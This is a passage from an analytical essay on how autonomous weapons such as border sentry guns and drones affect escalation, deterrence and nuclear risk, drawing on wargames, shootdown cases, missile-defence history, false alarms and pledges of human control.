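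The military talks address the problem more directly. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing suspended the existing hotline between the two defence departments in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, even though the hotline was meant for such crises. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since.

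Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent went further afterwards, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Read literally, the agreement Bessent described would rule out Phalanx's automatic setting, which the US Navy is unlikely to give up.

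Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. He wants governments to work them out before an accident happens. Two governments with automated guns along their border could start with the case of a gun firing on a guard post by mistake, and agree in advance who would call whom and how long all the other guns would hold fire.

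## Whether machine losses make war more or less likely

An attack on a border gun or a drone may destroy only equipment. Leaders who expect this may send machines where they would not risk soldiers, which creates more chances for a clash. But if an enemy destroys a machine, the same leaders have no dead soldiers to avenge and may let the matter drop. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls these the moral hazard effect and the escalation control effect, according to *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), an account of a talk he gave in February. The two effects work against each other, and both can occur.

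### A lower threshold for force

Soldiers' deaths reduce public support for a government, particularly in a democracy. Altmann and Sauer expect that using machines instead would reduce this loss of support. They cite Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, who said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" in other countries. They don't think fewer casualties alone would transform leaders' decisions, but they worry about machines that are also cheap and attack in swarms that are hard to stop, because these would reward whoever attacked first. A fixed gun also keeps soldiers out of danger, but it doesn't reward attacking first because it can't advance.

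*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) predicts different results depending on who is fighting. A strong country that invades a weak one with machines would face less opposition at home. Two equally strong countries might start limited clashes they thought they could contain, and some would escalate. The argument assumes, generously, that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then the danger would increase as the weapons improved, because better weapons can replace more soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

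Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to send machines. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) surveyed military officers and members of the public about hypothetical crises. He concluded that drones lead states to start military operations more often, mainly because nobody on their own side will die. But answering a survey is much easier than ordering an attack, and a real leader also has to consider allies and how the enemy will respond.

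Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, objects that the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics. That is true, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. The effect on total deaths depends on how many more wars there would be. If machines save a share *s* of the people who would otherwise die in a war, total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as frequent. Bogosian assumes that half of all war deaths are civilian. On that assumption, if both sides fought entirely with machines, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent for total deaths to rise.

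The trade-off is much worse when only one side has machines. If each army suffers a quarter of the deaths, replacing one army with machines saves that quarter, and a one-third increase in wars cancels the benefit. Bogosian puts the deaths in the Iraq War at about 4,800 on the American-led side, 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 civilians. An all-machine invading force would have saved about 3 per cent of those lives, so a 4 per cent increase in such wars would leave more people dead. Bogosian accepts that robots would probably do more harm in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence.

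A border gun can't be used to invade, so it lowers the threshold for force in a narrower way than a mobile weapon does. Its owner can hold ground where a garrison would be too exposed, and can send the guards it replaces elsewhere. Its operators can also shoot at people without risk to themselves, as operators have at the Gaza fence.

### Four lost drones and three lost crews

Bogosian also argues that machine losses can make war less likely, because clashes between machines have "less political sting" and a government can pay for a machine it has destroyed but not for a soldier it has killed.

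The best test of this idea is a set of wargames. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American military planners supporting Dakastan, an invented ally, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

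| What the team proposed or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone made jokes about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still wanted to respond with measures such as diplomatic protests, a show of force or threats of sanctions. One team planned to send fighter jets with the next drone, which would have put pilots back in danger.

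Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is one in 35. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to bombing the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response when the lost aircraft was a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued or captured, so the officers were reacting to an attack on a person and not only to a death.

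The games have limits. Nobody played Katunia, so they tested a single decision rather than a whole crisis. The players were American and nearly all military, whereas a president would also think about voters. The Predator was cheaper than the crewed aircraft, at about $4 million against $17 million, although the teams that had lost a crew never mentioned money. Lin-Greenberg adds that a country might respond more strongly if it kept losing drones. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone, so restraint after a loss may encourage more attacks.

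### Shootdowns since 2015

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of its crew died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, moved air defences into the area and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The two cases differed in more than the airman's death. Russia had been able to deny owning the drone, but it could hardly do the same for the jet because the surviving crew member was on the news.

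The most important case came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said the same day that "we had nobody in the drone" and that it would have made a big difference if a crew had been aboard. By his own account, the American military was ready to strike three Iranian sites that night when he asked how many people would die. A general told him 150, and he called off the attack ten minutes before it was due because he thought it was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

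The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, but it also shows that the restraint can be weak. If his account is accurate, the United States came within ten minutes of killing 150 people over the loss of a machine. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the missile and drone forces of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that a crewed American patrol plane had been flying nearby and that his men had chosen not to shoot at it. The lack of a crew therefore seems to have made the drone a more attractive target, even though it may also have made the American response milder.

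Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States used a drone to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. One death had led to much more violence than the loss of a $130 million aircraft. But deaths don't always have this effect. When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, President Nixon sent a large fleet to the area but did not attack.

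More recently, Russia has repeatedly flown drones into the airspace of NATO countries, which usually try to shoot them down. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* contrasts this with September 2025, when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. This suggests that governments find it easier to fire at drones than at pilots. But they also have a practical reason to do so, because a pilot can answer a radio warning and turn back, while a drone may be carrying a bomb to a preset target.

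### More incidents, each less likely to grow

The expected number of wars is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one grows into a war. If two rivals using crewed aircraft have ten incidents in a decade, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the expected number of wars is 0.5. If drones raise the number of incidents to 30 and cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.3. If incidents rise to 60 with the same 1 per cent chance, the expected number is 0.6, so the drones have made war more likely even though each incident is much less likely to lead to one.

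In these invented figures, the danger of each incident falls to a fifth, so drones reduce the risk of war as long as they increase the number of incidents less than fivefold. Nobody knows the real figures. The wargames measured how people respond to a loss, and the surveys measured how willing people are to send drones, but neither can show how many incidents a real rivalry will produce. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to expand. He does not claim that they prevent war, and he told MIT News that what will happen as they become more autonomous is still an open question.

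The calculation treats each incident as separate, although a government that ignores the first lost drone may not ignore the tenth. It also leaves out wars that leaders start deliberately because they expect drones to help them win. The political scientist Jason Lyall argued in 2020 that cheap drones make it easier to reopen frozen conflicts. That autumn, Azerbaijan had used them alongside thousands of soldiers to retake territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Because the drones supported soldiers rather than replacing them, the war is weak evidence of what happens when only machines are at risk.

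### Border guns and tripwires

Lin-Greenberg's evidence is about attacks that destroy machines. It applies when a border gun comes under fire, since South Korea could overlook the loss of a $330,000 robot more easily than the death of a guard. But sentry guns are built to shoot people, and when one kills someone, the fact that a machine fired the shot gives the other side no reason for restraint.

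Replacing guards with guns may also weaken deterrence, because deterrence sometimes depends on putting soldiers at risk. A tripwire force is a small group of soldiers too weak to stop an invasion but whose deaths would commit their country to fight. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He asked what a few thousand American troops could do in West Berlin, which Soviet and East German forces surrounded, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." The troops could not have held the city, but the United States could not have ignored their deaths, so Soviet leaders had to expect that an attack would start a larger war.

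An invader who destroyed a row of guns would not provoke the reaction that killing soldiers would. Restraint is welcome after an accident, but here it would help the invader. How much this matters depends on whose soldiers the guns replace. South Korea would fight an invasion of its own territory even if the first shells killed none of its guards. American troops in the country matter more as a tripwire, because the United States could otherwise decide to stay out. Replacing a South Korean sentry with an SGR-A1 therefore probably weakens deterrence only a little, but using guns to let American troops go home could weaken it a lot.

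Schelling also explained how giving up a choice can make a threat more believable. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, which leaves the enemy to decide whether there will be a battle. A gun that fires automatically works in a similar way, because an attacker can't hope that the guard will run away or that the operator will hesitate. But this works only if the attacker knows about it. Samsung has always denied that the SGR-A1 has an automatic mode, and a secret automatic mode can't deter intruders, even if it can kill them. The owner also hasn't really given up the choice if an officer can restore human authorisation by changing a setting.

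The automatic threat is also small, because it commits the owner only to firing a machine gun, not to fighting a war. Suppose an attacker would lose 100 units in a full war, and the chance of war is 60 per cent if the attack kills guards and 40 per cent if it destroys only guns. With guards alone, the attacker's expected loss is 60 units. With guns alone, if they are certain to inflict 5 units of damage, it is 45 (5 + 40). The guns would have to inflict 20 units to deter as well as the guards. Placing guns beside the guards would raise the expected loss to 65, but the guards would still be in danger.

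All of this assumes that tripwires work, which scholars dispute. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces often fail to deter, because an attacker may expect to seize its objective before help arrives and because the deaths of a few soldiers do not reliably bring their country into a war. A 2020 RAND study led by Bryan Frederick found that heavy American ground forces abroad were associated with fewer wars, but it found much less evidence of this for lighter forces. Nobody invaded West Berlin, or South Korea after 1953, but much larger armies and nuclear weapons stood behind the troops in both places, so it is hard to tell what the tripwire itself achieved. Deaths can even lead to a withdrawal. After a truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983, the United States pulled its troops out of the city within months.

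If Reiter and Poast are right, a country loses little by replacing human guards with sentry guns, and may gain something if the guns slow an attack. That would support Velez-Green's view that fixed sentries help deter an invasion. If Schelling is right, the country should keep some soldiers beside the guns, which removes part of the reason for buying them.

### Lives saved and the risk of nuclear war

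Aguirre, one of the physicists who would exempt most defences against missiles and robots from a ban, has tried to compare the number of soldiers machines would save with the number of people who might die if machines made nuclear war more likely. He imagines a war in which *N* soldiers would die. The probability that this war or a related one turns nuclear and kills *M* people is *Pn*. If machines replace the soldiers, the *N* soldiers are spared, but the probability becomes *Py*.

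Expected deaths are *N* + *PnM* with soldiers and *PyM* with machines. Subtracting the first from the second gives the number of extra deaths that machines cause:

*PyM* − (*N* + *PnM*) = (*Py* − *Pn*)*M* − *N*

Aguirre instead gives the difference as (*Py* − *Pn*)(*M* − *N*), which does not follow from his premises. If machines leave the risk of nuclear war unchanged, they save *N* soldiers, but his formula gives a difference of zero. It also implies that machines increase total deaths whenever they raise the risk at all. In the correct version, they increase total deaths only if *Py* − *Pn* is greater than *N*/*M*.

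If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is one billion, this threshold is 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. The two formulas then give these results:

| Change in the chance of nuclear war | Correct difference | Aguirre's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 percentage points | 1,050,000 lives saved | About 1,000,000 saved |
| No change | 50,000 saved | No difference |
| Rises by 0.001 points | 40,000 saved | About 10,000 lost |
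| Rises by 0.005 points | No difference | About 50,000 lost |
| Rises by 0.1 points | 950,000 lost | About 1,000,000 lost |

The error hardly affects his main conclusion, which is that a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers saved. On these figures, an increase of one chance in 20,000 is enough. Aguirre assumes that *N* is tens of thousands at most, which is too low for a war like the one in Ukraine. But even with 500,000 soldiers saved, an increase of one chance in 2,000 would be enough.

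The threshold is far lower for border guns because they save so few people. If the guns along one border saved 50 guards, an increase of one in 20 million in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Probably no one could detect such a small effect or rule it out.

Bogosian answered with his own estimate, which started from 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts that involve states and supposed that automation would prevent a quarter of them. Over 30 years that would save about 650,000 lives (87,000 × 0.25 × 30). Aguirre had cited estimates of a 0.5 to 20 per cent chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, with one to seven billion deaths. If machines made such a war a tenth more likely than it is now, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 140 million.

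Bogosian's saving of 650,000 lives exceeds that cost only at the very bottom of the range. He suggested middle values of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths. If machines raised that chance by a tenth, to 11 per cent, the cost would be 40 million lives, which he accepted would far outweigh the saving. With those values, machines would do more harm than good even if they raised the chance only to 10.02 per cent. He replied that an increase of a tenth is too pessimistic, because an incident that kills fewer people is less likely to escalate.

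That reply could also mean there is no increase at all. If machines make nuclear war less likely, *Py* is smaller than *Pn*, and they save lives in both parts of the sum. If they make it more likely by even a few hundredths of a percentage point, the soldiers they save are too few to matter. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether *Py* − *Pn* is positive or negative, which nobody has measured. Aguirre expects it to be positive because autonomous weapons may react to one another too fast for people to step in. Bogosian gives more weight to the restraint that follows the loss of a machine. The wargames support his view of that restraint, but they used remotely piloted drones and an invented enemy, and the players never had to decide whether to risk a nuclear war.

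## Effects on nuclear deterrence

Automated weapons are most likely to change the risk of nuclear war if they threaten a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect the missiles they would need to retaliate by putting them in concrete silos, driving them around on lorries or hiding them in submarines. Some leaders and communication links must also survive so that someone can order a launch. An enemy can weaken this capability by destroying missiles before launch or by using defences to shoot them down in flight.

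### Guarding silos and guarding cities

Suppose country A has 100 missile silos and country B wants to destroy them. B aims two warheads at each silo in case one fails, so it needs 200. A then builds a defence that stops the first three warheads aimed at each silo. B now needs five per silo to get two through, or 500 in all. A has made the attack much more expensive without gaining any ability to attack B.

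Suppose instead that A defends its cities and can stop 95 warheads. If B attacks first with 1,000 warheads, 905 get through and the defence hardly matters. But if A strikes first and destroys all but 100 of B's warheads, the defence can stop 95 of those and only five land. Five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but a leader who thinks war is coming anyway might prefer five to 905. B's leaders can work this out too, which gives them a reason to fire before they lose their weapons.

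A silo defence can also work when it is too small to protect every silo. If B fires five warheads at each silo in the first example, A can use its 300 interceptors to save 60 silos and abandon the other 40. B can't know which 60 A will defend, so it can't avoid wasting warheads on them. A government can't abandon 40 cities like this. Real interceptors often miss, so both silo and city defences would do worse than in these examples, but a silo defence can fail often and still leave enough missiles to retaliate.

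A sentry gun can't protect cities or missile silos from nuclear warheads, because a falling warhead crosses the gun's 800-metre range in well under a second. The closest equivalent was probably Swarmjet, a scheme American engineers studied around 1980, which would have fired a cloud of small rockets at warheads just above a silo. Its range was too short to protect a city, so it would have been the stabilising kind of defence.

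### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Missile defence is the strongest case of a defence provoking a build-up. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to install interceptors around Moscow. American intelligence analysts also suspected that a chain of sites near Tallinn was a missile defence, although it turned out to be an air defence against aircraft. The United States was meanwhile developing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. From 1970 it put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, and from 1971 about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. Together they carried about 6,600 warheads, far more than Moscow's few dozen interceptors could stop.

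Multiple warheads also made a first strike more attractive. If two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles, an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo can destroy only 50 silos. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can target all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they agreed to reduce the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota, but shut the system down within months of completing it in 1975.

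Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, described the competition in 1967 as one of action and reaction. Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Pentagon's research, argued similarly that missile defence and multiple warheads encouraged each other. But Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) found other causes of the American multiple-warhead programme. The technology was within reach, the armed services wanted it, and planners had more targets than warheads. Soviet defences made the programme easy to justify, but it continued after analysts had changed their minds about Tallinn. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that there was no race at all, because American spending on strategic forces had been falling. Brendan Green argued in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders were seeking an advantage over the Soviet Union and not just a secure deterrent.

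After the treaty, both sides kept adding warheads for years even though they had nearly given up missile defence, which also counts against the simple version of action and reaction. In the SIPRI volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), Petr Topychkanov writes that the treaty allowed Moscow to spend more on offensive weapons, early warning and command systems. By some estimates, Moscow had previously spent more on developing missile defence and early warning than on its missile and space programmes combined.

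Britain feared that too few of its warheads would get past the Moscow interceptors, because it could count on having only one submarine at sea, with 16 missiles. It spent about £1 billion on a project called Chevaline, which removed one of the three warheads on each missile to make room for decoys. The Soviet defence clearly caused this programme, so a defence can provoke an expensive reaction without increasing the number of weapons.

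### Golden Dome

The United States left the treaty in 2002 and installed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, would combine defences on land, at sea and in space against missiles, aircraft and drones from any country, including Russia and China. Pogled.info's *Вашингтон вдига противоракетен щит за 1,2 трилиона долара*, a polemical Bulgarian article, gives the White House's cost estimate as $175–185 billion and outside estimates as $500 billion to $1.2 trillion over two decades.

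In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that the missile defence programme could provoke rivals even if it never works. Rivals have to plan for what the defence might become, because new missiles take years to build. The cheapest response is to put more warheads on existing missiles. No treaty has prevented Russia from doing so since February 2026, when New START, its last nuclear arms agreement with the United States, expired.

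The documented reactions to Golden Dome itself are protests. In a joint statement in May, Russia and China said that Golden Dome contradicted the principle of balance between strategic offence and defence, according to Soha's *Vì sao Nga*, a Vietnamese report. In September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States had weapons in orbit. The Kremlin called for space to be free of weapons, and China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop preparing for war there. In Caras y Caretas' *Las armas de EEUU en el espacio preocupan a Rusia y China*, the space-security specialist Victoria Samson suggests that the weapons are jammers. If so, Russia and China were reacting in September to weapons other than missile interceptors, though the general in charge of Golden Dome had already claimed two successful interceptor tests.

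The new Russian and Chinese missiles cannot be a reaction to Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that began in 2025, because they came earlier. China was building large new fields of missile silos by 2021. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the defences that followed. One was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead and would pass beneath any missile shield. The Russian weapons are fair evidence that earlier American defences influenced Russia, or at least gave Putin a public reason to build weapons he wanted anyway.

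*Risks of Racing* (Tiedens, 2026), a CSIS study, finds that Russian and Chinese perceptions of threat are "relatively inelastic" because they come largely from domestic factors and old distrust. This is a reason to doubt how much American restraint would achieve. In Richardson's equations, it would mean a small reaction *k* and a large standing grievance *g*. The study examined reactions to a possible nuclear build-up by the United States and its allies, so its finding applies only indirectly to missile defence. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) likewise attributes the nuclear tension between China and the United States more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy. A very expensive shield is unlikely to narrow those gaps, even if its designers intend it only for defence.

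The plan includes interceptors in orbit that resemble sentry guns. They would try to hit missiles in the few minutes before the engines burn out. Lamb and Grego warn that these interceptors would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to error. Like Phalanx, they would fire at a narrow class of objects with little time for anyone to approve the shot. But a mistaken shot by Phalanx usually endangers a nearby ship or aircraft, while an orbital interceptor might mistakenly destroy a rocket carrying a satellite during a nuclear crisis.

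### Six ways from AI to nuclear war

Missile defence is only one way automation could affect deterrence. The catastrophic-risk researchers Maas, Matteucci and Cooke list six ways military AI could make nuclear war more likely. Most of these have little to do with sentry guns.

| How AI could raise the risk | Example | What a sentry gun adds |
|---|---|---|
| Machines make nuclear decisions | Software orders a launch or picks targets | Nothing |
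| Leaders decide under more pressure | Fear of a rival's fast systems leads to haste | Little, unless a border shooting starts the crisis |
| Supporting systems fail | A fault in the power grid or in the transport of warheads | A small risk if the gun guards a nuclear site |
| False information spreads | A faked video misleads a government | Nothing |
| Hackers attack nuclear command | Malicious software blinds a warning system | Nothing |
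| Other military AI upsets the nuclear balance | Drones follow missile submarines | Possibly some protection for the nuclear forces |

Maas and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of escalation. A government may start a nuclear war deliberately because new technology has convinced it that it can win. It may also act on wrong information, or a third party may trick two rivals into fighting. A launch may also result from technical and human failures, without anyone making a properly informed decision. Better drones could lead to a deliberate war, whereas human control over launch mainly protects against launches caused by such failures.

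### Hunting submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because an enemy has to find them first. The United States has developed Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that can look for submarines, and cheap underwater gliders that it could deploy in large numbers. Some analysts think such machines could make submarines obsolete as a deterrent. In his chapter, Boulanin presents the counterargument that few of the machines' sensors can detect a deep submarine, those that can have a short range, and submarines patrol vast areas.

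A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, and a drone can detect it from five kilometres away. Each drone covers about 79 square kilometres (π × 5²), so covering the whole area would take about 127,000. But ten drones in a row could cover a strait 100 kilometres wide. Boulanin expects drones to be more useful in such narrow passages and near the enemy's ports. The drones therefore pose a greater threat to a country whose submarines must pass through a strait to reach the open ocean.

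An attacker also has to destroy every submarine at about the same time. If four are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all four is only 66 per cent (0.9⁴). One surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Missiles on lorries are easier to reach than submarines, but crews move and hide them, and Maas and colleagues report that engineers may lack enough reliable images of them to train recognition software.

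Large arsenals are very hard to disarm. If an attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 weapons, about 20 will survive on average. With the same success rate against 30 weapons, the attacker has a 55 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.98³⁰). These calculations assume that each attack is independent, but a shared weakness such as broken communications could disable many weapons at once. Still, better drones should worry a country with a few dozen missiles much more than they worry Russia or the United States.

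A government may also react to a threat that doesn't exist. Boulanin fears that a state might change its nuclear doctrine or field untested technology merely because it believes an enemy's AI could find its weapons. The enemy can't easily disprove this, because the important part of such an AI is software. Horowitz argues in the same volume that states with insecure arsenals are the most likely to automate their nuclear systems.

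### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Ukraine has already used drones against parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 one struck a radar station at Armavir that is used to detect nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. People steered the drones remotely, with software to help if the signal failed.

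Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, even though its published doctrine allows it to if an enemy attacks sites critical to nuclear retaliation. This is encouraging, but Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. Restraint would be much less certain if drones threatened most of its ability to retaliate, or if the attacker had nuclear weapons and might be about to use them.

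The attack on the bombers is also the clearest case in which automated guns could make nuclear deterrence more stable. A turret such as Sky Sentinel could protect aircraft on a runway from small drones, at least until the attacker adapted. Like the silo defence in the worked example, it would make a disarming attack harder without weakening anyone else's ability to retaliate.

Guns that target people could protect nuclear sites from terrorists and special forces. Boulanin thinks armed surveillance robots would suit this work because they don't get bored, and he gives the Super aEgis II as an available example. He notes that some lawyers think it would be lawful to let such a gun fire by itself inside a fenced area with no civilians, while others doubt it could judge whether a person was a legitimate target or how much force to use. A mistake could kill a guard or a technician, but the gun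 would have no connection to the missiles it protected.

Attacks on command posts are more dangerous than attacks on individual aircraft, because many countries use the same radars, satellites and communication links for conventional and nuclear forces. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton calls this "entanglement". *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) describes how this could cause a war to escalate. If one side sends a swarm to destroy radars and command posts so that its own aircraft can get through, the other side loses part of its nuclear warning system and can't tell whether a nuclear attack will follow. Its leaders may then launch their missiles while they still can.

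Klare sees a similar danger in cyberattacks on these systems and in hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and may carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Neither requires autonomous weapons, and a crewed aircraft bombing the same command post would cause the same confusion. Autonomy adds to the danger if it lets an attacker hit many such sites at once. A sentry gun fixed at a border can only hit sites close to that border.

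### Petrov and other false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have used computers since the 1950s, because a missile can arrive within half an hour and people can't sort the radar data quickly enough. These systems have produced false alarms. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which displayed a large Soviet attack. Operators checked the radars and found nothing. In June 1980 military commanders told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 220 missiles were on their way, and then raised the figure to 2,200. He was preparing to tell the president when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Technicians traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

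The best-known false alarm took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a satellite warning system called Oko reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He could not confirm that the warning was false, but he thought it strange that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

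No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, and the other Soviet warning systems showed no attack, so his superiors might have concluded without him that the alarm was false. But the Soviet Union planned to launch as soon as it had warning of an attack, so its leaders would have had only minutes to question a wrong report. Petrov also drew on knowledge of how a country would be likely to start a nuclear war, which the computer did not have.

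Independent sensors provide another safeguard. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each produce one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times. The two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years (525,600 minutes in a year ÷ 20). But if the same faulty software interpreted the data from both, they could raise a false alarm together every year. John Borrie, who describes these incidents in Boulanin's volume, therefore wants to keep detection separate from the decision to respond.

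Machine learning could help a radar distinguish missiles from other objects and so reduce false alarms. But operators may be less likely to question a more reliable system. Psychologists call this problem automation bias, and it contributed to the Patriot shootings in 2003. An officer who had seen the system get everything right for ten years might have been less willing than Petrov was to doubt it.

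### The Perimeter system

Soviet leaders also worried that an American attack might kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1974 they approved work on Perimeter, a command system that became operational in 1985. If it received an order to launch, it would fire rockets that broadcast the order to missile silos, submarines and bombers across the country.

Specialists disagree about how much Perimeter could do by itself. Borrie describes a partly automatic system, which many English-language writers call Dead Hand. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and sensors would then check for tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure that indicated nuclear explosions. If the system detected these signs and had lost contact with the leadership, it would give a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. Those officers would still have to act, though after years of drilling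 they might do so without thinking.

In Topychkanov's account, the machine has more control over retaliation. After detecting an attack, it sends a request for a yes or no to the General Staff. If nobody answers, it sends the request to the president's nuclear briefcase and then to the command centres of the missile forces. It starts the retaliation only if none of them respond, and authorised people can cancel the process at any stage. Other researchers believe that the Soviet Union never activated the fully automatic part and used only the command rockets. Russia froze the system in 1995, but the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was operating again.

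Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. But the system could not make American leaders more cautious, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. It also created a new danger if the sensors were wrong and communications failed at the same time. Borrie links the system to fears of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. Those fears may have sped up the project but cannot have started it, because Reagan announced the plan in 1983, nine years after work on Perimeter began.

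Border guns can't have set the precedent for Perimeter either, because South Korea began funding the SGR-A1 nearly twenty years after Perimeter became operational. The two systems also share very little technology, since the SGR-A1 recognises a person in front of a camera and Perimeter combines evidence of nuclear explosions from across a country.

### Pledges of human control

Maas and colleagues find that few states seem interested in letting a machine order a nuclear launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. Russia did not join either statement,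 although Topychkanov writes that it has kept a human in the loop in its nuclear systems.

Leaders' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are credible because few presidents would want to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. A state with a small arsenal that feared a sudden attack on its leaders would find such a promise harder to keep. None of the promises is a treaty, and inspectors would have the same trouble checking launch software as checking the software of a border sentry gun.

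As of late 2026, the Lima statement is probably still the clearest commitment that Washington and Beijing share on AI and nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. It would cover nuclear weapons if he meant it literally, but neither government has published a text. Pogled.info claims that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States also signed a declaration there that nuclear war must not be fought. One polemical article is not enough to establish that, and the declaration it describes does not mention human control.

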